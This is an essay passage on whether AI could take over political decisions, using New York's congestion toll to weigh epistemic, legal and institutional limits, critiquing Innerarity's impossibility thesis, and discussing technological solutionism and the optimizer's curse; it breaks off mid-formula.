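# Can AI take over political decisions? Epistemic, legal and institutional limits

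## What it means to automate a political decision

A political decision binds a whole community and settles which goals count and whose interests come first. Automating one means letting a computer system's output take effect in place of a choice by voters, a parliament or a minister. Governments have long used software for smaller matters, such as calculating a tax bill or checking a benefit claim. AI has led people to ask how much further automation could go, and Albania has already given an AI system the title of minister.

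People have different reasons for doubting that machines could take over politics. The philosopher Daniel Innerarity argues in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023) that AI is by its nature unsuited to political judgement, however far the technology advances. Others point to the law, which reserves public power for people who are accountable for its use, or to the way governments organise their work. Another worry is that even if machines could govern, their government might have nothing to check technological solutionism, the habit of treating social and political questions as problems that technology can fix.

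### Three decisions in one road charge

New York City's road charge is a useful running example. Most cars pay $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at busy times, and the toll is the first of its kind in the United States, according to Transport Topics' *Federal Judge Backs MTA in New York Congestion Toll Case*. People had to decide whether to introduce the charge and how much it should be, and every day a person or a machine has to work out which drivers owe it.

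The state legislature decided whether to have a charge. The New York State Senate's *Establishment of central business district tolling program* (2019) required a public body, the Triborough Bridge and Tunnel Authority, to set up the scheme. Legislators drew the zone themselves and left out the riverside highways. The money is to finance $15 billion of work on the transit system. The decision was fully political because it takes money from people who drive into Manhattan and spends it on people who ride the trains, and its opponents have kept contesting it. Two suburban counties sued to stop the toll, as Uebelacker reported in *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll* (2026). The federal government also tried to end the scheme. It lost before a judge in March 2026, and its appeal was still running in November, as Colon described in *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial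 King* (2026).

Deciding who must pay today, and how much, is more routine. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's transit, explains in *About the Congestion Relief Zone toll* that the charge depends on the type of vehicle, the time of day, any credits for crossings already paid for, and the method of payment. Overnight the rate drops by 75%. If a car has no electronic tag, a camera photographs the plate and the MTA mails a bill to the registered owner. This is an administrative decision, meaning one that applies existing rules to a particular case. The camera can misread a plate, but there is a correct reading to check it against.

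The price falls between the two. The New York State Senate's *Central business district toll* names two goals, less congestion and money for capital projects, and lets the authority set the toll. This is a normal arrangement in American government. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) notes that Congress can empower agencies to make rules and decide cases "in pursuit of specified objectives". On paper, the price is therefore a calculation. The MTA's board voted 11 to 1 for $15 by day and $3.75 by night, in line with a review board's advice, as METRO Magazine reported. But Governor Kathy Hochul postponed the plan in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start, and drivers now pay $9. The cut of two-fifths probably reflects a different view of how much drivers should have to pay, since Manhattan's traffic is unlikely to have changed enough to explain it.

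So a decision that is administrative in form can still contain a political one. When software makes such a decision, it can settle a trade-off between values while the result looks like a neutral computation. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) calls this danger "values laundering" and recommends that AI make clear what officials are deciding and leave the decision to them. The article also notes that critics have made the same complaint about scientific advisers.

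### Four degrees of automation

"AI sets the toll" could describe four degrees of automation. At the lowest, the system *advises* by forecasting traffic at tolls of $9 and $15, and the board is free to use or ignore the forecasts. At the second, the system *drafts* the whole toll schedule, which staff then rework before a vote. At the third, the system *decides subject to approval*, which means it picks the prices and the board can only accept or reject them. At the highest, the system *decides alone*, and the toll changes without a vote. This is full automation, in which the output takes effect without a human deciding or approving it.

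Engineers have long drawn up scales like this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, presents a recent scale in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. It also has four levels, which PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* lists: the system recommends, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no person involved.

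A system that acts unless a person stops it is hard to classify. For example, a toll might change every hour while an engineer watches with a stop button within reach. Nobody has to decide anything for the new price to take effect, so the toll is fully automated by the definition above. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) defines a fully automated system more strictly, as one that runs without human involvement or oversight, so the engineer's oversight would disqualify the toll. People who disagree about whether a government has "fully automated" something sometimes disagree only about whether human oversight rules out full automation.

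*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an AI agent's degree of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. The paper sorts agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions of their own) by the role left to the user, which shrinks from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Even the most capable model has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, or if it is used only to write memos for the board. A simple agent can run unattended if its task is narrow enough, as New York's toll cameras do when they make decisions all day without human involvement.

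### Rules, objectives and language models

The kind of system matters as much as the degree of automation. Billing for the toll follows fixed rules. People wrote down the conditions (weekday, ten in the morning, passenger car, valid tag) and the matching charge, which software can look up. If a charge seems unfair, someone can find the rule that produced it and change it.

A system with an objective function works from the other end. Its builders do not write the answers. They choose a quantity for the system to make as large or as small as possible, and the system searches for the prices that do so. The toll statute comes close to being a specification for one, since besides naming the two goals it obliges the board to secure a minimum annual revenue, in a clause that Public.Law's *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1704-A* reproduces. Write *p* for the toll, D(*p*) for the hours that drivers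 lose in traffic and R(*p*) for the revenue. One way to build the system is:

- choose *p* to make D(*p*) as small as possible, provided that R(*p*) stays at or above the minimum.

A dearer toll keeps more cars away, so this system goes on raising the price until so few drivers are left that revenue has sunk to the minimum. But the builders could just as well swap the two goals:

- choose *p* to make R(*p*) as large as possible, provided that D(*p*) stays below some limit.

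Unless the limit on delay is very tight, the system now stops at a lower toll, where a further increase would lose more revenue from drivers who leave than it would gain from those who stay. Both versions serve both of the statute's goals, but they produce different tolls, and the person who chose between them may have thought of it as a programming decision.

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that reads and writes ordinary language. Its training had an objective function as well, but this measured roughly how well the model predicted the next word and, later, how well its answers scored with people or other programs. Nobody gave it a measure of congestion to optimize. Asked for a toll, it will produce a price with reasons, drawing on what people have written about tolls, including their disagreements. Asked again in different words, it may produce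 a different price. Officials can therefore consult a language model on a question for which nobody has defined a quantity, but they will be less sure what objective, if any, the answer serves. The OECD's definition of an AI system covers both cases, since it refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". The kinds of system can also be combined, since a language model can write the fixed rules, or set up the objective function and run the search.

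Any claim about what AI cannot do in politics has to hold for the strongest recent models. In mid-2025, Feng and colleagues already cited agents that fixed software faults, shopped online and operated a computer much as a person does. By late 2026, the strongest models, working alone or in large teams of agents, often finished software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. They had also solved mathematical problems that specialists had worked on unsuccessfully for decades. The methods for aligning and monitoring them were still imperfect.

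Governments use AI much more modestly. In the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 31 of 36 member countries reported using AI in their internal processes, but only 13 in policymaking. The answers cover 2023 and 2024, so the figures have probably risen since, and they leave out Germany and the United States. Since the previous survey, the share of countries using AI in policymaking had risen only from 33% to 36%, while the share using it internally had risen from 70% to 86%. The policy uses are also modest. Britain's Parlex, for instance, has a purely advisory role, searching what members of parliament have said on a subject so that ministers can prepare. The OECD attributes the gap to policymaking's more disputable judgements and stricter demands for privacy, transparency and representation, as well as to skills shortages and old computer systems.

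### Three kinds of obstacle, and a test

That list mixes different kinds of explanation, which can be separated by asking what would have to change for each obstacle to disappear. An *epistemic obstacle* is a limit on what a system can know or judge, and only a more capable system could remove it, if anything could. A *legal obstacle* is a rule that forbids a machine's decision or makes it void, and a legislature can repeal it without any change in the technology. An *institutional obstacle* comes from how organisations work, who answers for what and who gains, and removing it takes a reorganisation.

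Suppose a company offers New York a system that would set the toll every hour on its own, and the state turns it down. One official objects that the system has no data on how drivers behave at $25, so its forecasts at that price are guesswork. This objection is epistemic, and more data or a better model might resolve it. If the official adds that no data could show how much a faster bus is worth to a city, it is less clear that any system would help. A lawyer objects that the statute gives the power over tolls to the authority, and that a price its board never adopted would invite a lawsuit. The legislature could remove this legal obstacle with an amendment. A budget official objects that the MTA is counting on the toll to fund its building plans, so the agency would have every reason to choose settings that bring in more money, and that voters will have nobody to blame when the price triples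 during a train strike. These problems are institutional, and the remedy is to give the system to a separate body and put a named official in charge of it.

Resolving one objection does not resolve the other two. Even with perfect forecasts, the board would still have to vote, and amending the statute would not improve the forecasts. These objections are easy to confuse. The fact that the law does not allow a machine to make a decision is not evidence that it would choose badly, and an excellent test score does not determine who resigns when things go wrong.

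The kinds of limit sometimes depend on each other, and the test is only rough in those cases. For example, legislators may have required a human signature because they distrusted the computers of their day. Better computers would remove the reason for the rule, but the rule would still bind until legislators repealed it. The obstacle is legal, but the epistemic worry behind it may be out of date.

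### Technocracy and legitimacy

The test is harder to apply to the objection of a New Yorker who accepts that the system forecasts well, that the law permits it and that a named official is accountable for it, but who still thinks the people of New York should set their own tolls. This objection is about legitimacy, the right to rule.

*Output legitimacy* is the claim to rule that rests on good results. A defender of the toll who cites the $500 million it raised in 2025 (Uebelacker) is appealing to it. *Procedural legitimacy* rests on how decisions are made and who takes part. Judge Lewis Liman appealed to this second kind when he ruled for the toll in March 2026. ABC7 New York's *Federal judge rules NYC's congestion pricing can continue, ending lengthy legal battle* quotes a passage in which he lists the bodies behind the scheme (Congress, the state's elected legislators and its elected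 governor) and concludes that "the democratic process worked," without mentioning whether traffic had thinned.

Most writers value both good outcomes and popular authorization but disagree about which comes first. Innerarity thinks that democracies usually decide better than the alternatives, but that their authority ultimately comes from the people's authorization. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) likewise bases legitimacy on informed consent, but accepts that good outcomes matter "to some extent".

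*Technocracy* is government in which technical experts, or machines in their place, choose the policies, and it focuses almost entirely on results. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a chapter in which Bertsou and colleagues compare human and automated technocracy. They find that both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but that AI can make those decisions harder to understand, to question and to hold anyone accountable for. New York's toll plan was partly technocratic, because a review board recommended the $15 charge, but an elected governor was still able to stop it. A governor would keep that power if an AI system only advised, as the review board did, but would lose it if the system decided alone.

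A better system would not remove the New Yorker's objection. A new law might, but only if the people had a real part in making it and could repeal it later.

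## The argument that AI cannot make political decisions well

The New Yorker who wanted the people to set their own tolls accepted that a machine might do the job well. Innerarity, by contrast, thinks AI is bad at the political part of such a decision and will stay bad at it, however much it improves.

His targets are people who expect machines to take over politics once the technology is good enough, whether they welcome or dread this. For example, Arandjelović, of the University of St Andrews, argues for using AI to replace democratic systems with better ones. *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism* (König and Wenzelburger, 2021) mentions similar calls amid widespread dissatisfaction with politicians.

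Innerarity's paper in *AI & Society* is only five pages long. He submitted it in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public, and some of its examples are dated. He repeats its thesis in the last chapter of his 2025 book on a critical theory of AI, according to *Reseña de Innerarity (2025) Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (Urteaga, 2026), a favourable review by a colleague at his university. *Intelligenza politica e intelligenza artificiale* (Greblo, 2025) applies much the same argument to systems that learn from data, but it shares so much of the paper's structure and so many of its examples that it is better read as a restatement than as independent support.

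### The argument step by step

Innerarity writes in continuous prose, but the argument has roughly this structure:

1. Political decisions, in the strict sense, are the ones people have to take under ambiguity, uncertainty and contingency.
2. Algorithms can solve only problems that someone has already defined, in clear categories that a computer can calculate with.
3. Algorithms cannot tell what is relevant to a situation outside the frame that their builders set.
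4. These limits belong to the nature of the technology, so better data and more computing power will not remove them.
5. Therefore AI cannot take over the properly political part of politics without making it worse.

The first premise depends on three terms that are easily confused. *Ambiguity* means that people can reasonably describe the same situation in different ways and disagree about the goal. One New Yorker sees Manhattan's crowded streets as a traffic problem, and another sees them as the result of decades of subway neglect. *Uncertainty* means that nobody can be sure what a choice will lead to. *Contingency* means that things could have turned out differently and could still change. For example, legislators left the riverside highways out of the toll zone, but their successors could include them.

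Innerarity contrasts all this with administration, which sorts cases into standard categories. He also draws on the German writers Koster and Herzog. Koster contrasts calculation, which simplifies, with a pluralism that keeps questioning itself. Herzog argues that forcing ambiguity out of decisions would also narrow the range of opinions and values in a society.

Innerarity calls the resulting limit "less normative than epistemological". He means that AI lacks the ability to make political decisions properly, rather than that governments would be wrong to hand them over. He thinks that no better system would ever remove this obstacle, which is unusual for an epistemic one.

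### What "impossible" means here

Although the paper's title refers to impossibility, Innerarity allows that a take-over could happen if a government gave an AI system tasks for which it is not fully competent. He calls this an "inappropriate substitution" and expects it to bring "regrettable losses" and a run of bad decisions on central political questions. So he considers it impossible only for a take-over to match or improve on human politics.

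It is misleading to call an AI take-over of political decisions "impossible", because AI could replace political judgment and do the job badly. Innerarity's own wording is often milder. The abstract ends by saying that a take-over of political logic "does not seem likely", and Innerarity (2025), in *Governance of Algorithms*, again says "unlikely". In *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, a UOC interview about his 2025 book, he describes the growing use of algorithms in decision-making as "unstoppable". These statements are consistent, because governments can use a tool more and more even if it does the job badly. The choice of word matters in practice, because calling a bad substitution impossible implies that no safeguards against it are needed. Safeguards are especially important because officials might not notice what had been lost, since a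 toll schedule from a system that had overlooked something important would look like any other.

If "impossible" is read as "worse", the thesis is that machines make worse political decisions than people, which requires a standard for comparing them. Innerarity makes such a standard hard to find by claiming that overwhelming reasons almost never precede a political decision. If nobody can show that $9 is a better toll than $15, it is hard to see how anyone could show that a machine's choice of $12 was a mistake. His best reply is probably to judge decisions by how they are made, so that a decision is bad if it ignores something that mattered or treats a disputed goal as settled. According to premises 2 and 3, machines are bound to make decisions this way, so most of the argument depends on those premises.

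### Zeros and ones

Part of the case for premise 2 is that computers are binary. Innerarity writes that algorithms have "a 0/1 logic that is the complete opposite of ambiguity". This confuses the hardware with what it represents. Eight binary digits can stand for 256 different values, and a few dozen can record a probability such as 0.62 to several decimal places. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to each of the many thousands of word fragments that could come next. Nerve cells also either fire or stay silent, and this doesn't limit people to thinking in yes and no.

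Innerarity partly anticipates the objection. He says that systems that work with likelihoods still end in binary responses, because a computer can handle nothing else. Many of them do end that way. A system that puts the chance that a claim is fraudulent at 0.62 must either flag the claim or let it pass. But human decisions often have to end in a yes or a no too. An official reviewing the same claim must also flag it or let it pass, and some of the MTA board members who voted 11 to 1 for the toll may have had mixed feelings that the count doesn't record.

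A better argument is that calculating with a social situation requires turning it into numbers, which makes unlike things comparable. Innerarity connects this with an old ambition to make human affairs calculable and therefore controllable. Greblo gives the example of fairness, which is hard to count. The objection works well against a system that sets a toll to minimize delay while keeping revenue above a minimum. Only delay and revenue affect the toll, so a nurse who drives in because the buses are unreliable at the end of her shift counts the same as any other driver.

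This argument works less well against a language model. Greblo correctly points out that a neural network also assigns numbers to letters, words and sentences. But those numbers reflect how people use the words, so they keep much of the ambiguity in that usage. Someone who asks a current model whether the toll is fair will usually be given several senses of "fair" and told that the answer depends on which one is meant. So turning words into numbers does not by itself remove the ambiguity. Somebody removes it by picking one quantity to stand for success, which is awkward when there is no political agreement on which quantity to use.

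### Rules, cats and common sense

Innerarity describes algorithms as best suited to "if… then" decision trees, and AI's world as a set of facts that follow logically from rules. This is a fair description of toll billing, but it was already out of date for machine learning when he wrote it. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), an article that contrasts algorithmic decisions with Hannah Arendt's political thought, gives a more accurate account. Programmers do not specify all the steps of a learning system in advance. The system tries strategies, receives feedback on its answers and adjusts, and even its programmers may be unable to follow how it reaches a result. The article gives the example of a spam filter that counts words such as "click" and "guarantee" and sorts a fairly high share of mail correctly without analysing what the messages mean.

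Innerarity says that algorithms cut information off from its context. Spam filters are a good example, since one may well throw away a friend's email that says "I guarantee you'll love my mother's soup". A language model takes in the whole sentence and the messages before it, so a current one is unlikely to make the same mistake.

Greblo turns from rule-following systems to learning systems, but says that adding statistics does not change the substance of the problem. One reason Greblo gives is that AI remains a tool for pursuing ends and has none of its own. This may be true, but it is a different objection from the claim that AI cannot cope with vagueness. A civil servant who drafts a toll schedule for a policy she dislikes also works towards ends that other people chose, and she can do it well. Greblo also accepts that engineers may one day imitate the human mind and get similar results,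 but holds that such a system could not judge how context bears on a decision. These claims are hard to reconcile, since people get many of their results by judging context.

In Innerarity's best-known example, a child can recognise a cat after seeing two pictures, while a machine needs an enormous number. This was a fair comparison with image-recognition systems trained from nothing, but a model that has already learned from a large collection of captioned pictures can often identify a new kind of object from a few examples or a written description. That earlier training still takes an enormous number of pictures, and language models are also trained on far more text than any child hears. However, the child has spent a couple of years looking at things before seeing the two pictures, and Innerarity himself credits evolution with people's skill at deciding on scarce information. People do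 seem to learn from less, but this does not show that a machine decides worse once it has been trained.

It is also unclear whether learning from few examples is the skill most needed in politics. When information is scarce in politics, it is usually because the situation has few precedents, as at the start of a pandemic. A cabinet and a trained model would then both reason from cases that only partly resemble the new one.

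In the UOC interview, Innerarity attributes the difference to common sense, by which he means the ability to grasp the context of a situation and fill in missing information. He says machines lack it and "everything has to be spelled out for them". This is wrong about current language models. Someone who asks a model to write to the MTA about a toll bill for a car sold in March does not need to explain that the new owner should pay, or that the letter should give the date of the sale. AI agents that finish a day's software work fill in many such gaps. They also fill some of them wrongly, often with great confidence, so people may still have more dependable common sense. But that is now a difference of degree, which researchers can measure. It has also shrunk within a few years, and premise 4 does not allow for this change.

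Innerarity's evidence in the interview is a Dutch benefits system that treated mistakes by migrants with poor Dutch as fraud. He says a human would have understood immediately. This is good evidence against letting that kind of system judge benefit claims, but it doesn't show much about what future systems can do, since a language model would probably notice that the writer was struggling with Dutch. The case also concerns an administrative decision, while his thesis is about political ones.

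### The frame problem

Premise 3 comes from *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), a paper by the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. They wanted a computer to plan by logical deduction. A programmer would write formal sentences describing a situation and what each action changes, and the computer would then prove that a series of actions reaches the goal.

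They found that describing what each action changes was not enough. In one example, a person looks up a telephone number and then makes a call. To prove that the plan works, the computer needs an extra sentence saying that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. No rule of logic supplies that sentence. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might have to write 100,000 sentences about what stays the same.

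Logicians later found shorter ways to do this. One method uses a single rule for each fact:

- *F* is true after an action if and only if the action made *F* true, or *F* was true before and the action did not make it false.

With 1,000 facts, this takes 1,000 rules. For many purposes it solves the original technical problem.

Philosophers borrowed the name for a broader problem, the one that matters for politics. A system with a vast number of facts available has to find the few that bear on the case at hand without checking all the others. Daniel Dennett, whom Innerarity cites, illustrated this with three robots that each have to rescue a spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The first knows that the battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, but it pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come along too. The second considers the side effects of its actions,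 and the bomb goes off while it is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third can tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but it spends its time listing the ones to ignore.

Innerarity thinks that AI cannot escape this difficulty, and that the difficulty does the most harm in politics, which has to deal with situations nobody planned for. He has a strong case for systems with a fixed objective. A system whose only goal was to reduce traffic delays in Manhattan would have got its best score in spring 2020, when the streets were empty. Its objective would not have accounted for the pandemic or for the subway losing most of its riders.

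Language models learned which facts matter from an enormous amount of text, which shows what considerations people tend to raise about each subject, rather than from rules written by programmers. A model's answer about a road charge is likely to include the effects on disabled drivers, delivery firms and the neighbourhoods where diverted trucks will end up, even if the question mentioned none of them. Whether this solves Dennett's problem or only gets around it makes little difference to the quality of the decision, as long as the answer includes the right considerations. Only experiments can show how reliably it does, because a general account of what computers are cannot settle the question.

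It is still reasonable to worry about how AI would handle new considerations in politics. Greblo, following the Italian scholar Torchia, says that an algorithm projects the past forward and does not imagine the future. This is no longer true in general, because AI systems have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. But other people or a computer program can check a proof, and there is no comparable way to check whether a consideration that nobody has raised before should count in politics.

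In politics, people often disagree about what is relevant. For example, they may disagree about whether the convenience of New Jersey commuters, who cannot vote in New York, should count as much as that of Manhattan residents. A language model can raise this question unprompted, which Innerarity's account would not lead one to expect. But neither a model nor a person can answer it by getting better at spotting relevant facts, because the dispute is about who matters and how much.

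### When all the facts are in

Part of Innerarity's argument does not depend on current technology. Suppose a system could predict the effects of any toll without error. In a made-up example, a $9 charge makes the average trip 8 minutes shorter and raises $500 million a year. A $15 charge makes it 12 minutes shorter and raises $700 million, but 10,000 low-wage workers give up jobs they can reach only by car. More data would not help the city choose between the two charges, because it already knows their effects. Innerarity writes that politics begins "when we know everything that can be known" and it is still not completely clear what to do.

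This seems right, and it would hold for any future system, since nothing in the reasoning is specific to computers. It is less clear what it proves about AI. In *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica*, Innerarity concludes that human decision-making is inevitable in any technological environment. But the example shows only that some decision is inevitable. A board, a governor or a machine could make it, or someone could toss a coin, and in each case the facts would not have required the result. That is a useful point against a technocrat who claims that the calculation settled the toll, but it applies to a committee of human experts as much as to an AI system.

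The openness of political choices does not show that people are better than AI at making them. If political questions have better and worse answers regardless of what people decide, a more capable system might find the better ones, and Innerarity would need to explain why it never could. If there are no such answers, people have no special knowledge of them either.

Innerarity comes close to a solution when he criticises the "democracy of recommendations", which would infer what citizens want from the traces they leave online, much as Amazon does to recommend products. He objects that what people want depends on what they say they want. Urteaga goes a little further in a summary of Innerarity's book, and raises the possibility that democracy gives people a way to discover their preferences by weighing them together. On this view, some political questions have no answer until people have worked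 one out.

A driver might oppose any toll in January, talk in the spring to a neighbour whose bus has started to arrive on time, and by June accept a lower toll with an exemption for night workers. A system that set policy from her January opinions would have got her June view wrong, even though its data about her was accurate. More data would not have helped, because in January she had not yet formed that view.

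This is the most promising form of the epistemic argument, partly because it doesn't depend on claims about binary logic or cats. It has limits, because a system might learn to predict, perhaps rather well, how opinions change in discussion. But if the system's decision replaces the discussion, the opinion it predicted never forms, and nobody can check the prediction. A system that only helped people hold the discussion would avoid this difficulty, but it would no longer be making the decision.

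*Old Facts, New Beginnings* bases a similar argument on Arendt. For her, judging a public question involves imagining how it looks to people in other positions, and political action includes the ability to start something new together. The article argues that algorithms would raise concerns even if engineers had solved all problems of bias and discrimination. When algorithms take over decisions, people lose occasions to meet as equals, exchange arguments and decide jointly, and a democracy probably needs citizens who are used to doing this. This would be a loss even if every decision turned out well. Its size depends on what a government automates. Citizens lose very little if a system adjusts a toll every hour within limits that the legislature has debated, but they lose the whole debate if the system decides whether to have a toll at all.

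### A normative argument beside the epistemic one

Innerarity also appeals to popular authorisation and says openly that his case for democracy is normative. This argument is compatible with the epistemic one but separate from it, and readers can easily mistake the strength of one for support for the other.

Two imaginary cases show that the epistemic objection and the objection about authorisation are separate. In the first, New Yorkers vote after a long public debate to let an AI system set the toll for five years, and they keep the right to dismiss it at any time. The system has popular authorisation, but it may still overlook things that matter. In the second, an agency installs a system without asking anybody, and the system makes excellent decisions by any standard. The epistemic objection no longer applies, but the objection about authorisation is as strong as before.

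So a lack of authorisation does not show that AI would decide badly, because the same objection would apply to an AI that decided brilliantly. Innerarity can consistently hold both that AI lacks authorisation and that it would decide badly. But several of his premises about the technology are now outdated, and much of his conclusion's remaining appeal comes from normative considerations, although his paper presents the limit on AI as mainly epistemological.

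### Protection against error

Innerarity makes another epistemic argument, which deserves more attention than the examples about cats and binary logic. He calls pluralism, the review of decisions and limits on the concentration of power "epistemological strategies", meaning ways of guarding against mistakes. In the UOC interview, he traces this to Spinoza's idea that people are unlikely to all keep making the same mistake.

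If five officials each have a 30% chance of misjudging whether a toll will reduce traffic, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be wrong only about 16% of the time. If all five follow the advice of one AI system that is wrong 30% of the time, the majority will also be wrong 30% of the time.

A system with an error rate of 10% would beat the five officials, so this argument, too, depends on how good the technology becomes. The calculation also assumes that the officials make independent mistakes, which they do not if they read the same newspapers. Copies of the same model do not make independent mistakes either, and different models trained on much the same text may share many of their errors. Finally, the calculation assumes that the question has a right answer, so it applies to forecasting traffic but not to deciding whose interests should come first.

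Elections, an opposition and a free press also let people notice and reverse a bad decision, whoever or whatever made it. This function does not depend on error rates in this way. Greblo describes the final safeguard as the power to decide again. Engineers can give an automated system a review procedure, but the procedure offers little protection if only the system can start it. Somebody outside the system has to be able to reopen both the decision and the question of what the system is for. That depends on how a government organises itself, so the obstacle is institutional and remains for as long as the system can make mistakes.

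## The argument that automated government would have no limit on technological solutionism

If nobody outside an automated government can reopen the question of its purpose, there may be nothing to stop it from treating every issue as a problem for technology to fix.

### From technological fixes to solutionism

The hope that engineers could deal with social problems is much older than today's AI. Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, proposed "technological fixes" that would ease a social problem without first changing people's attitudes. Alvin Weinberg, who ran the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US federal research centre, thought persuasion was slow and uncertain. He liked the contraceptive coil because a woman has to be persuaded only once, rather than having to remember a pill every day. He also suggested that nuclear plants could desalinate seawater for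 Californians, so that they could have more water and keep their lawns green.

Some of his fixes were much worse. In 1965, police brutality set off six days of riots in Watts, a Black district of Los Angeles. According to a book review in Technology and Society, Weinberg wrote to a presidential adviser to suggest air conditioners for slum dwellers, reasoning that riots usually happened in hot weather. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, thinks he even hinted that engineers could eventually replace lawmakers. But Weinberg admits in his article that fixes tend to replace one social problem with another, and that technology "will never replace social engineering", meaning the use of law, education and organisation to change behaviour.

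Weinberg also noticed that a neat solution draws attention to the problem it solves. He doubted that Americans would have worried so much about running out of energy if nuclear power had not been available as a solution.

The writer Evgeny Morozov considers this a danger. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), excerpted in Policy Options, he describes solutionism as recasting complex social situations as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions", or as processes that the right algorithm could optimise. He says solutionism goes beyond applying simple fixes to hard problems, because many of the supposed problems "are not problems at all". Inefficiency and ambiguity can be useful in politics. For example, it is inefficient for a parliament to debate a bill three times, but doing so gives opponents time to find faults in it.

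Sætra and Selinger (2024), in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, object that calling a proposal solutionist, in Morozov's sense, condemns it before anyone has examined it. They define a *techno-fix* neutrally, as a technological remedy for a social problem that makes little use of political power or economic incentives and leaves social norms alone. *Techno-solutionism* is more ambitious, relying on science and engineering to transform society and typically changing its norms. By these definitions, better-timed traffic lights would be a techno-fix, but New York's toll is not, even though it uses cameras, because it works by making driving more expensive. Sætra and Selinger's examples of techno-solutionism include replacing human institutions and decision-making with computer systems that manage a country's policies.

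They also think Morozov is too confident about which problems are fake, since a diagnosis that looks wrong may be correct but unfamiliar. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to the argument about automated government. If replacing human decision-making with computers is techno-solutionism by definition, calling an AI government techno-solutionist is not yet a criticism. Critics have to show that such a government would keep intervening even when no available remedy works or there was no problem to begin with.

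### How the argument runs

The argument combines claims from several writers:

1. If AI needs only better technology to take over politics, no limit on it is insurmountable in principle.
2. Every failure is then a reason to get more data or a better model, and never a reason to stop.
3. A system that only returns solutions never answers that there is nothing to solve.
4. If no human takes part, nobody else gives that answer either.
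5. Therefore, nothing in an automated government would stop it from treating every question as a technical problem.

Innerarity states the first claim but rejects it. Step 2 extends his description of his opponents, who think the only thing stopping AI from governing is that its data and computing tools are not yet good enough. Step 3 is closer to his own view that algorithms are "unable to question whether something makes sense or is valid". MacQuillan, in *Public policymaking*, similarly says that AI produces thoughtlessness, which includes an "inability to critique instructions". Step 4 follows from taking people out of the process altogether.

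The conclusion depends less on step 1 than it seems to, and mostly on the other steps, because a limit on what a system can do well does not limit what it will attempt. An AI government would still govern if it were bad at politics, and a rule could make it stop even if it were very good at it.

Step 2 describes a habit that people already have. In April 2020, the Dutch government announced a phone app to support its contact tracers, who could not keep up with the spread of Covid-19. Siffels and Sharon (2024), in *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, followed the plan through policy documents, press conferences and parliamentary debates. By the time the app came out that autumn, officials presented it as a way to find contacts faster and more completely than tracers could, and no longer as relief for overworked tracers. The test of success changed too. Early in April the government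 aimed for 60% of people to use the app, but by the end of the month it said the country should start using the app and then see how effective it was. Throughout, the proposed solution remained a smartphone app. Siffels and Sharon call the tracers' workload an "orphan problem" because it prompted the technology and then dropped out of the discussion.

Whether step 3 is true depends on the system's design. A program that searches for the best toll can return only a toll. A language model can also reply that the toll is fine as it is, or that the question is based on a mistake, so MacQuillan's "inability" is too strong.

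But researchers have found that models are not very good at declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested leading models on questions they should not have answered, such as maths problems with missing information. The models did badly on most sets of questions, and larger models did no better. Training models to reason at length made their answers more accurate but made the models worse at declining. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models could detect that a question had no answer but often answered it anyway.

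This tendency seems to come from training, and people can change it. *AbstentionBench* found that carefully written instructions helped. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also attributes the tendency to reasoning training, and reports that rewarding models for reasoning efficiently made them better at declining. Only small models were retrained in that study, and the other two papers date from 2025, so the strongest current models may do better. But noticing that a maths problem lacks a number is much easier than telling a government that what it wants to solve is not a problem.

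### Twenty useless interventions

Even a system that can choose to do nothing may almost never choose it. Suppose a system compares 20 ways to reduce Manhattan's traffic, such as new signal timings or parking rules, with doing nothing, which scores 0. All 20 are useless, so their true value is also 0. The system's estimates are right on average, but each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The system picks the option with the highest estimate.

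It will do nothing only if all 20 estimates are zero or below. Each has a one-in-two chance of this, so the chance for all of them is:

- (1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576, or about one in a million.

The winning intervention will also look good. The largest of 20 random draws from this distribution is 1.87 on average, so a useless intervention will seem nearly two standard deviations better than doing nothing. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest one introduces bias because that estimate is usually too high.

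*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Its example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, has three worthless options, and the winner looks 0.85 better than it is. A system comparing those three with doing nothing would still do nothing one time in eight. The problem gets worse with more options, so it is more serious for an AI system that can produce thousands of proposals. With 10,000 useless proposals, the best one would look about 3.85 better than nothing.

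In reality, some interventions work. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting some of their paper's figures, confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. The illustration is therefore an extreme case, but it is the relevant one when a government ought to leave something alone.

Smith and Winkler's cure is to combine each estimate with what was already known about interventions of that kind. Suppose that the true values of traffic measures vary around 0 with a standard deviation of *t*, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 1, as before. If a measure's estimate is *V*, its corrected estimate is:

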